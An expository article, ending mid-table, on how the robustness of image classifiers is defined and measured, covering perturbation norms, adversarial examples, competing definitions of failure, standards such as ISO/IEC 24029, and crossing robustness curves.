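# Defining and measuring the robustness of image classifiers

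## What does it mean to call an image classifier robust?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "car", "airplane" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values that a training procedure sets using labelled pictures. Robustness, loosely, is a classifier's ability to keep working when its input changes. For example, someone may have tampered with the picture, fog may obscure the scene, or the picture may come from a part of the world that the training pictures did not cover. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that changes barely visible to a person could make accurate networks return wrong labels. Standards bodies and legislators have since adopted the term, but they do not all define it the same way.

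### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network classifier combines them through many layers of simple arithmetic and produces one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2.0 for "car", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.1 for "airplane" become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier returns the label with the highest value, here "car", and that value is its confidence. The same sequence, from pixel intensities to class probabilities to a label, is the formal model of a classifier in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of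 neural networks* (2023), an international standard on checking networks by mathematical proof.

A classifier's scores can change considerably without changing its label. If a slight haze lowers the score for "car" from 2.0 to 1.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the label is still "car", but the confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.44. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the user needs from the output.

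During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and uses the gradient, a quantity from calculus, to adjust the network's internal values in the direction that reduces the error. One can also hold the network fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image, which shows how changing each pixel value would raise or lower a score. Many attacks on classifiers use this second gradient, as do many methods for explaining classifiers.

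### Perturbations, attacks and attribution maps

A perturbation is a change δ to an input image x, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers mostly measure its size with an ℓp norm. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) defines ℓ∞ as the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 as the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ0 as the number of values that differ. Another ℓp norm, ℓ1, is the sum of the absolute changes. The choice of norm can determine which of two perturbations is smaller. In an image with 150,528 values, raising every value by one level gives an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of about 388, while raising a single value by 200 levels gives a size of 200 under both norms. The first perturbation is therefore smaller under ℓ∞, and the second is smaller under ℓ2. The largest size that a test permits is its budget, written ε.

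An adversarial example is an image changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier mislabels it. Serban and colleagues credit the term to work by Christian Szegedy and others on neural networks around 2014, though researchers had defeated spam filters in a similar way ten years earlier. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Formally, they minimised ‖x′ − x‖p subject to f(x′) = ŷ, where f is the classifier, x the original image, x′ the altered image and ŷ the wrong label. An exact solution usually can't be found because the space of possible changes is vast and irregular, so an attack, the algorithm that does the searching, only approximates one. The threat model sets the limits on an attack by stating which perturbations are permitted and what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting the attacker has the whole network, including its internal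 values, while in a black-box setting the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

Adversarial training is a defence that runs an attack on the current pictures at each training step, then trains the network on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The aim is low error on the worst perturbation within the budget, which is harder to achieve than low error on clean pictures.

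An attribution map explains a prediction by scoring the importance of each pixel or region. Saliency maps are a common kind. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe them as showing how much each pixel influences the prediction of a given class, with colours marking the most important regions. A map of a dog photograph might highlight the ears and muzzle, or it might highlight things that aren't part of the dog, such as the lead and the grass. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relied on, which a person cannot judge just by looking at the map.

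### Robustness as a relation with five parts

Philosophers have argued that the sentence "this classifier is robust" is incomplete, because it treats robustness as a property that a model has on its own. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adopts a definition from an earlier philosophical account of robustness in machine learning. It defines robustness as the relative stability of one thing, the target, when something intervenes on another, the modifier. Ben Braiek and Khomh base their definition on the same account and adopt two further requirements from it. A claim of robustness must state the domain of changes, because a test needs something definite to vary. It must also state a tolerance, meaning how much performance may change, because few applications need performance to stay exactly the same. They expect a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical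 decisions than for one that detects spam.

A complete claim that an image classifier is robust has five parts: what must stay the same, under which kinds of change, up to what size of change, how much failure is acceptable, and how results on single images are combined into one figure.

A definition of robustness could require the label, its correctness, the confidence, or the accuracy over a whole collection to stay the same when images change. For single images, researchers use three formal definitions of failure that do not always agree in practice. Even with accuracy as the agreed target, there is room for dispute. Suppose one classifier is right on 95% of clear pictures and 76% of foggy ones, and another is right on 80% and 72%. Ben Braiek and Khomh report a robustness score that divides accuracy on changed images by accuracy on the originals, which gives 0.80 for the first and 0.90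 for the second. By this score the second is more robust, and only the second would pass a rule that accuracy may fall by no more than ten points. A driver in fog would still be better off with the first, which is right more often on foggy pictures. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the usual practice of judging robustness by task accuracy lacks a theoretical justification.

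A claim of robustness applies only to changes of a particular kind and size. ISO/IEC's standard gives the example of a system that captures faces, where the face should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of it typically needs to be visible for detection. A buyer can see from such limits what range of conditions the tests cover. Many changes have no such obvious scale, so the tester has to invent one or use a stand-in. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention that a developer whose photographs come from a region where it seldom snows can mimic snow by adding a patch of white pixels to a picture of a traffic sign. This is convenient, but results with the patch may not carry over to real snow.

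The rule for combining images affects what a robustness claim covers. ISO/IEC distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one sample image and its variants, from global robustness, which concerns all possible inputs. A local property might be that every rotation of a particular car picture by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". Proving this for one picture does not prove it for another. One might therefore want a global guarantee with a fixed radius ε: whenever the classifier labels any realistic image a "2", it also labels every realistic image within distance ε a "2".

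Hornischer shows that no useful classifier can meet this guarantee. Suppose a classifier labels one handwritten digit "2" and another "3", and the first can be morphed gradually into the second without leaving the set of realistic images. If we cut the morph into steps shorter than ε, the guarantee requires each image to have the same label as the one before it, so the final image must be labelled "2" as well, which contradicts its label of "3". A classifier that meets the guarantee must therefore give the label "2" to every image or to none. The argument depends on the assumption about morphing, which Hornischer calls intuitively plausible but does not defend at length, because the paper's main theorem replaces it with other principles. Hornischer considers two ways to avoid the result, rejecting a radius that varies from image to image as too weak and treating a probabilistic version of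 the guarantee as a promising start.

A useful classifier has boundaries between its classes. If realistic images lie close to those boundaries, a small perturbation will change the labels of some of them, so no test should require every label to stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget, so it depends on which images are in the test set.

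### Three claims under one word

The table fills in the five blanks for three situations in which people commonly speak of robustness. The particular numbers are illustrations.

| | Attacker altering pixels | Camera in fog | Photographs from a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | The correct label on each image | Accuracy on the same scenes, with and without fog | Accuracy on a different collection of images |
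| Under which changes | Any perturbation inside the budget | Fog, real or simulated | New streets, signs, cameras and customs, in whatever mixture occurs |
| Up to what size | 8 of 255 levels per value (ℓ∞) | Visibility down to 100 metres | No agreed unit |
| Failure tolerated | One successful perturbation counts as failure on that image | A drop of 5 points | A drop of 5 points |
| How results combine | Share of images with no successful perturbation | Average over images and fog densities | Average over the new collection |

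One kind of robustness does not logically imply another. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of up to 8 levels per pixel may still fail in dense fog, which shifts many pixel values by far more than that. A classifier can also have good average accuracy in fog and still misclassify every picture when a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation is added. Whether these kinds of robustness tend to occur together in real models is an empirical question, which benchmarks of noise, blur and weather help to answer.

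The new country also differs from the other two cases because there is no original image to compare with. A test of fog can use pairs of images showing the same street with and without it. Photographs from Jakarta are not altered versions of photographs from Berlin, so the tester can only compare accuracy on two separate collections. Accuracy can differ between them even if no type of image is new. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of cars and 75% of motorised tricycles. It scores 93% on streets where nine vehicles in ten are cars, and 85% where the two are equally common. The ISO/IEC draft standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) treats such a shift as a robustness concern, giving the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women whose actual users are 80% men. The shift could equally be called a change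 in workload, since the model's response to any single input stays the same.

### Official definitions

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC cover the robustness of neural networks in their joint 24029 series. Part 1 gives an overview of methods, Part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal proof, and Part 3, a December 2025 draft that may change, covers statistical methods. Part 3 defines robustness as the ability of an AI system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No classifier could meet this definition if it were read literally. The drafters evidently know this, since they acknowledge in the next sentence that "multiple related properties" lie behind the general goal.

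The definition settles roughly one of the five parts, that performance must stay the same, but does not specify the measure of performance. The draft's procedure leaves the other decisions to the organisation doing the testing, which must document the intended domain of use, state whether it is assessing behaviour inside or outside that domain, specify the expected response where the method needs one, and fix a threshold before the test. The draft also describes how to measure robustness to attacks, by counting the images misclassified under a fixed maximum perturbation. It does not prescribe the norm, the maximum or the strength of the attack, so two firms could both follow this method and publish figures that should not be compared.

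Part 2 is stricter about what a claim must contain. Its central notion is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A stability criterion must state the range of inputs and outputs it covers, and a classifier meets it only if the decision stays the same for every input in that range. For an accurate comparison of two networks, ISO/IEC requires that they perform the same task and that the criterion apply to the same domain and prove the same objective for both. The standard leaves users to choose the range and any rule for combining results from many test images. Even so, these three conditions are the closest the series comes to a rule for ranking models, and many published comparisons of "robust" classifiers probably do not meet them.

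Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify a norm, perturbation size, tolerance or averaging rule, and it leaves the "appropriate level" to future benchmarks and measurement methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, treats robustness and generalisability as the same thing, the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". Users must still decide which circumstances to consider, how severe they should be, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. NIST also discusses adversarial examples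 under security.

The official texts classify adversarial attacks differently. ISO/IEC's draft includes adversarial robustness in robustness within the intended domain, while the AI Act and NIST treat attacks mainly as a security matter. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report good robustness in the Act's sense for a camera system that any competent attacker can defeat, provided the report covered attacks under another heading.

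### What reviews of the research found

Academic usage is also inconsistent. For *A.I. Robustness* (2022), Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues gathered about 100,000 search results, removed duplicates and irrelevant work, and summarised the remaining 380 papers. They concluded that robustness is "ill-defined" because different branches of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints. Depending on the paper, the "performance" that robustness is supposed to preserve meant accuracy, precision, running time or, circularly, robustness itself.

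In their review, Tocchetti and colleagues define robustness generally as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters, meaning errors in the network's internal values. But they then divide the field into robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to natural perturbations, both of which concern changes to the input. A network could tolerate errors in its internal values and still fail on a slightly altered picture, or the reverse.

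Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, searched more than 3,000 documents and analysed over 400 papers, including 15 standards. They call the ISO/IEC definition widely accepted. This is compatible with the earlier verdict, because people can agree on a definition that leaves out the contested parts. Wang and colleagues also found that ISO/IEC documents disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. The quality model for AI systems lists robustness as one component of reliability, while two other documents treat reliability as something that robustness includes. They also record a change of wording, from the "ability" to maintain performance to the "degree" to which a system maintains it. Measuring that degree requires making the five choices that the definition omits.

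Even the split between attack and accident, which both reviews use, has no standard vocabulary. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness and counts image rotations and shifts as corruption. Wang and colleagues report that other authors use "out-of-distribution" for abnormal inputs in general. ISO/IEC's draft uses the term for conditions outside the intended domain, but defines robustness to distribution shift in its clause on robustness inside the domain. Ben Braiek and Khomh also distinguish robustness from generalisation. They consider good performance on new data of the familiar kind necessary for robustness but not sufficient, a distinction that is lost when NIST equates the two terms.

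### Why explanations need an ordering

Some researchers hold that more robust classifiers are easier to explain, for example because their attribution maps highlight shapes that a person would recognise as relevant. Testing this requires at least two models and a way to decide which is more robust. If one classifier resists small pixel attacks better and the other copes better with fog, "the more robust model" doesn't identify either one until somebody specifies the five parts. Two research groups could therefore study the same two classifiers and disagree about whether the more robust one has clearer maps, without either group making an error.

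The literature links robustness and explanation in several ways that are easy to confuse. Tocchetti and colleagues distinguish work that uses explanations to make models more robust, work on how stable explanations are when inputs change, and work on how methods for improving robustness affect a model's explainability. Only the third bears directly on the claim. An attribution map that barely changes when the image changes may still be a poor account of what the model relied on.

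Comparing a classifier's robustness with the quality of its attribution maps may also be circular. ISO/IEC lists "relevance" among the properties for assessing robustness. Assessing relevance means using interpretability techniques to analyse how the inputs influenced an output, then judging whether that output is acceptable. According to the draft, a person makes this judgement subjectively, one input at a time, and generalising from it amplifies the bias. If the robustness score already includes a person's judgement of the attribution maps, robustness will correlate with good maps partly because of how it was scored. A fair test has to measure robustness from the classifier's outputs alone and assess the explanations separately.

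## What counts as a failure when an image is changed?

After an attack changes a test image, the tester must decide whether to compare the classifier's new answer with its answer before the change, the correct label that came with the original image, or the correct label of the changed image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in earlier research on adversarial examples and named each one.

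### Three definitions

Let h be the classifier and c the function that gives every image its true label. The original image is x, and x′ is any version of it within the budget.

| Definition | x′ is a failure if | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Only the classifier's answers |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The true label of the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The true label of the changed image |

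The risk under each definition is the probability that a randomly drawn image has at least one failing x′ within the budget. With a budget of zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier. Image benchmarks usually compute robust accuracy as one minus the corrupted-instance risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls corrupted-instance robustness "constant-in-the-ball" and error-region robustness "exact-in-the-ball", and describes the first as the most widely used.

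A one-dimensional example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose each "image" is a single number x between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The true class is positive above 0 and negative below it, but the classifier has learned a boundary at 0.1, so it mislabels the 5% of inputs between 0 and 0.1. The attacker may move x by up to 0.05.

- Under prediction change, the attacker succeeds when x lies within 0.05 of the learned boundary, between 0.05 and 0.15. That interval has length 0.1 out of a total of 2, so the risk is 5%.
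- Under corrupted instance, a truly positive x fails if the attacker can obtain the answer "negative", which is possible from 0 to 0.15. No truly negative x can reach the learned boundary. The risk is 7.5%.
- Under error region, the attacker succeeds by moving x anywhere into the stretch from 0 to 0.1, where the classifier is wrong. This is possible from −0.05 to 0.15, so the risk is 10%.

The three definitions disagree about some individual points. At x = 0.03, the classifier wrongly answers "negative", and the attacker can't change that answer. This is not a failure under the prediction-change definition, but it is under the other two. At x = −0.03, the classifier correctly answers "negative". The attacker can move the point to 0.02, where the true class is positive but the answer is still "negative". This is a failure only under the error-region definition.

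The definitions can also rank classifiers differently. The next table adds a classifier that is always right and one that outputs "negative" for every input.

| Classifier | Error rate without changes | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 (always right) | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Boundary at 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Always "negative" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 52.5% |

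The constant classifier is the best of the three when failure is defined as prediction change, and the always-right classifier is no better than the one with the misplaced boundary. The always-right classifier also has a corrupted-instance risk of 5%, although no perturbation can make it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues point out that only the error-region definition guarantees that a perfect classifier has zero risk.

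All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original images and no change within the budget alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. It fails in the example because a change within the budget can move numbers near 0 across the true boundary.

### A learning problem where the definitions diverge

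Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest rules a computer can learn. The input is a string of bits, and the true rule answers "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier has its own list, which may differ from the true one. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip to cause a failure. They proved that if the classifier's list has length |h|, robustness under prediction change is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), and robustness under corrupted instance is between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. If the two lists differ, error-region robustness depends instead on the length of the shorter list, and is between one sixteenth of that length and that length plus one.

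The gap became large in an experiment with strings of 100 bits. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list and deletes any bit that is 0 in a training example labelled "yes". When the true list has 20 bits, a random string is labelled "yes" about once in a million times, so the 7,232 training strings almost never included one and the algorithm deleted nothing. The classifier then answered "no" to practically every string and was almost always right.

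An attacker who wants to change the classifier's answer must turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. Making the answer wrong takes only about 10, because the attacker only has to flip the bits on the true list that are still 0. The correct answer then becomes "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The classifier therefore looks about five times as robust under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition as under the error-region definition. The gap was much smaller for a second algorithm, which keeps its lists short, so the gap depends on what the classifier has learned as well as on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default.

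### Who labels the changed image?

That recommendation is hard to follow with photographs. A test set gives the true label of each original image, but an attack produces new, unlabelled images, often many before it finds one that works. Asking a person to judge each one would be slow and expensive.

A measure of distance under which a small change never alters the class would avoid this problem, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If images of the same class were always closer to each other, by some measure, than to images of any other class, one could classify any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

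In practice, researchers compare the classifier's answer for the changed image with its original answer or the original label, and assume that the true label is still the same. Diochnos and colleagues consider this reasonable for images that look alike to people. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), the same three researchers also name image classification as a setting where the definitions coincide. People can help check whether they do by looking at the changed images.

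If the assumption fails for an image, a classifier can't satisfy both definitions there. Suppose a permitted change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that answers "3" for every permitted change passes the corrupted-instance test but misclassifies the 5. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call the altered digit an invariance-based adversarial example, because its true class has changed and the prediction has not. They give the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether it is darker or lighter than mid-grey. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very resistant to ordinary attacks. But it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical, even when they look quite different to a person.

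### Digits that changed class

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that digit as closely as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

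With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program changed the label people gave to 37% of its digits, and the hand-made alterations changed 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the program changed 21%. On the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. These percentages come from few images, but every defended model tested agreed with the new labels less often than the undefended network.

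They also tested a model whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 could move the prediction away from the original label. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. One failure within the budget counts against an image, so the model's robust accuracy on those 50 digits can't exceed 12% under the error-region definition. The proof is still correct, because it only guarantees that predictions match the labels of the original digits.

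A budget of 0.4 is very generous, allowing each pixel to move by 102 of 255 levels, and the choice of budget is certainly part of the problem. But for any digit, some smallest change alters its class. With a budget larger than that change, a robust classifier has to keep the old label when the class changes, while with a smaller budget it may still be sensitive to larger changes that don't affect the class. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to the training made models' labels match people's more often, but models trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that no model became highly robust to both kinds of example through ordinary adversarial training.

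### Photographs at the usual budget

The assumption also has exceptions at a budget that researchers commonly use for colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255 levels. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, a record at the time. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions.

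An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. About 39% of these were "deceptive", meaning that most labellers made the same wrong choice as the classifier. If the majority judgement sets the true label, the classifier's answers on these deceptive images aren't errors under the error-region definition. The other invalid images showed no clear object of the labelled class. Leaving out all 727 raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The labellers would have averaged about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they could recognise every image the classifier got right.

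This evidence has limits, as all three people belonged to the research team. They also checked only the images that had fooled the classifier, so the correction could only raise its score. A permitted change may be able to turn some of the 7,371 images counted as successes into another class without altering the prediction, and the error-region definition would count those as failures. Still, 727 images are 7% of the test set, more than the gap between many competing models. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, perturbations of the same size that fooled one model "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, though it gives no count.

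Some altered images have no correct class, so a classifier without a "none of these" option can only be wrong about them. In the experiments of *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), recognisable objects become coloured noise while the model's label stays the same and its confidence stays close to 100%. Keeping the label counts as a success under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage" class to the true labels for such images, but exclude the images from their definition of invariance-based examples, which must have a new, recognisable class.

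### Stability and correctness

Prediction change measures stability, or whether the answer stays the same. Corrupted instance also requires the answer to be correct. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) builds the second property from the first by calling a classifier robust on an input if it is stable there and its original answer is correct. The paper adds correctness because a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, is perfectly stable but useless. Jacobsen and colleagues use the same example to argue that researchers should track accuracy, sensitivity to harmless changes and invariance to meaningful ones, since a constant classifier gets the best possible result on sensitivity and the worst possible on invariance.

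A single figure that combines stability and correctness does not show how many of the errors the change caused. Suppose an attack reduces model A from 95% accuracy to 50%, and model B from 60% to 48%. Model A is still more accurate, but it keeps only 53% of its correct answers, while model B keeps 80%. Most of model B's errors under attack were already present, since its error rate was 40% before the attack and rose by only 12 percentage points, compared with 45 for model A.

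These figures don't establish that model B is more stable, because they don't cover the images that each model got wrong at the start, where an attack might turn one wrong answer into another. The prediction-change risk is between 45% and 50% for model A, and between 12% and 52% for model B. To find out which is more stable, a tester would have to attack the misclassified images too, which is unnecessary for measuring robust accuracy.

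The first postulate in Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen's *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (2021) is that robustness is independent of accuracy. They accept the consequence that a constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer, is always maximally robust. Their framework describes how images change with a probability distribution over the altered versions of each image. A classifier's basic robustness at an image is the probability that its answer stays the same. An overall score combines these probabilities across images, and can do so by averaging them or by counting only the images whose answer is certain not to change.

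Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of the original images, and the changes alter the true label with probability at most t and the classifier's answer with probability s. Its accuracy on the changed images is then at least a − t − s, because a wrong answer on a changed image requires that the original answer was wrong, that the true label changed, or that the classifier's answer changed. With 95% accuracy, a 1% chance of a changed label and a 4% chance of a changed answer, the classifier is right on at least 90% of the changed images. Using this formula requires an explicit estimate of how often the changes alter the true label.

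Tibo and colleagues think that some disputes in the field, such as whether robustness conflicts with accuracy, arise largely because researchers mean different things by robustness. The table of three classifiers supports this view. Replacing the misplaced boundary with the true one leaves the prediction-change risk at 5% but lowers the error-region risk from 10% to zero, so whether the more accurate classifier is also more robust depends on the definition.

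There are practical reasons to measure correctness and stability together. A bank that screens cheques wants correct readings, so a stable misreading is no use to it. Ranking models by stability alone would also favour those that have learned very little. But a researcher who asks whether less sensitive models have clearer attribution maps needs to know how sensitive each model is, and robust accuracy also depends on how many unchanged images the model classifies correctly. Reporting clean accuracy beside robust accuracy lets readers calculate the share of correct answers that stay correct when the images are changed, but this share doesn't measure stability over all images, as models A and B illustrate.

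### Can checks on sample images show that a model is robust?

Whichever definition testers choose, they apply it to a finite sample of images. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that such checks can never show that a classifier is robust. They count a changed prediction as a failure of local robustness. If inputs can vary continuously and the classifier gives more than one answer, some inputs lie on a boundary between classes. An arbitrarily small change to one of these inputs can change the answer, so local robustness fails there for every budget above zero. Hornischer's morphing argument led to a similar conclusion for realistic images, but Izza and Marques-Silva allow every possible input, so they don't need to assume which images are realistic.

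Their worked example has a single input value and five training points. The points at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. A standard program learns a boundary at about 0.6946 and classifies all five correctly. If checked only at the training points, the classifier would count as robust for any budget below about 0.0054, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, but if checked at the boundary itself, it would not count as robust for any budget.

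Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for failures in five networks used in research on formal verification. Their program joined two copies of each network and used a solver to search for two inputs within the budget that received different labels. For three of the networks, it found such a pair at every budget tried, down to 0.001, each time in less than a minute. For the other two, it ran out of time after an hour. They conclude that VNN-COMP, a verification-tool competition that draws its test points at random from existing datasets, can't establish that any network is robust.

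The objection refutes an unqualified claim about every input, such as "this classifier is certified robust". Local results still hold. A proof that the answer is constant within 0.005 of the point 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946. A robust accuracy of, say, 70% also stands, because it already allows for some images to fail.

The main reply, which Izza and Marques-Silva discuss, is that testers draw their images from the distribution of inputs they expect in use. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a random sample of 1,000 points would contain about 50 prediction-change failures, which gives a sound estimate of the 5% risk. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that testers have to infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, that an unlikely input can still occur, and that conditions drift after the test. These are good reasons not to treat an estimate as a guarantee,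 but they apply equally to clean accuracy, which researchers also estimate from samples.

Calzavara and colleagues, who work with decision trees, offer a partial remedy for unlucky samples. In their illustration, a classifier scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another whose points lie close to those of the first. They propose a measure called "resilience", which requires a classifier to be robust at each test point and stable at every point in a small neighbourhood around it. This gives 0.4 for both test sets. Resilience is still a proportion of sampled points, so the score is more cautious but doesn't establish robustness on all inputs.

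Another remedy is to let the classifier abstain. Calzavara and colleagues describe how to convert any classifier into one that answers only where it is provably stable and abstains elsewhere. Two inputs that differ by no more than the budget then never receive conflicting labels, which meets a modified version of the global requirement. With a budget of 0.05, the classifier with its boundary at 0.1 would abstain between 0.05 and 0.15, on 5% of inputs. It would still wrongly answer "negative" for every number between 0 and 0.05, even though those answers would be stable.

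## How do the size and type of permitted change affect which model looks more robust?

Most published comparisons allow only one type of change to the image, set by a norm, and one maximum size, called the budget. The choice of norm and budget can determine which model looks more robust. The classifier that is most robust to tiny changes may be the least robust to larger ones, and a classifier trained against faint changes to the whole image may fail when an attacker heavily alters a few pixels.

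### From single distances to a curve

Robust accuracy describes a whole set of test images at one budget ε. The minimal adversarial distance belongs to a single image, and is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it. If the classifier is wrong from the start, the distance is zero. An image therefore counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when its minimal distance is larger than ε. For n test images with distances d₁, …, dₙ,

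ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / n.

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy, ρ(ε), against the budget ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. Some researchers plot the robust error, 1 − ρ(ε), instead.

Suppose model A has minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 levels on five test images, and model B has 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4.

| Budget (levels) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
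| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% |

The curves cross at a budget of 4 levels, so a tester who chose a budget of 2 would call model B more robust, while one who chose 5 would call model A more robust.

Because attacks only approximate the smallest perturbation, the curves that researchers measure with them lie on or above the true ones.

### Four defences compared in 2020

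Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plotted curves for small CIFAR-10 networks trained with four published defences: adversarial training; a "robust loss", which limits the worst-case error during training; "margins", which combines adversarial training with a penalty for class boundaries close to the training images; and "universal margins", which uses a variant of that penalty meant to work for all ℓp norms at once. The table gives the networks' robust errors under ℓ∞, so lower is better.

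| Training method | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Margins + adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Universal margins | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| No defence | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Its last place means little, because the difference is only 0.01 and both errors are estimates made with attacks. The reversal between adversarial training and the robust loss is much better supported, since adversarial training is ahead by 0.05 at the smallest budget and behind by 0.19 at the largest. Risse and colleagues consider all three budgets reasonable, since papers at the time typically tested CIFAR-10 at 10/255 or less. The networks are now of historical interest, because the 2024 classifier of Bartoldson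 and colleagues has a robust error of about 0.26 at 8/255.

Risse and colleagues also proved that curves can cross in almost any pattern. For any two separate, finite lists of budgets, there is some set of data and some pair of classifiers for which one classifier is ahead at every budget on the first list and the other is ahead at every budget on the second, even though both make no errors on unchanged inputs.

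The proof uses inputs that are single numbers. All negative examples lie below −10 and all positive examples above 10. Classifier P has its boundary at −10 and classifier Q at 10, so both are always right. A small budget can make P wrong only on negative examples, because the positive ones are more than 20 away from its boundary, and can make Q wrong only on positive ones. One can therefore shape the two curves independently by choosing where to put the examples. Put one seventh of the data at 10.5 and two sevenths each at −11.5, 12.5 and −13.5. The robust errors are then:

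| Budget | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 3/7 |

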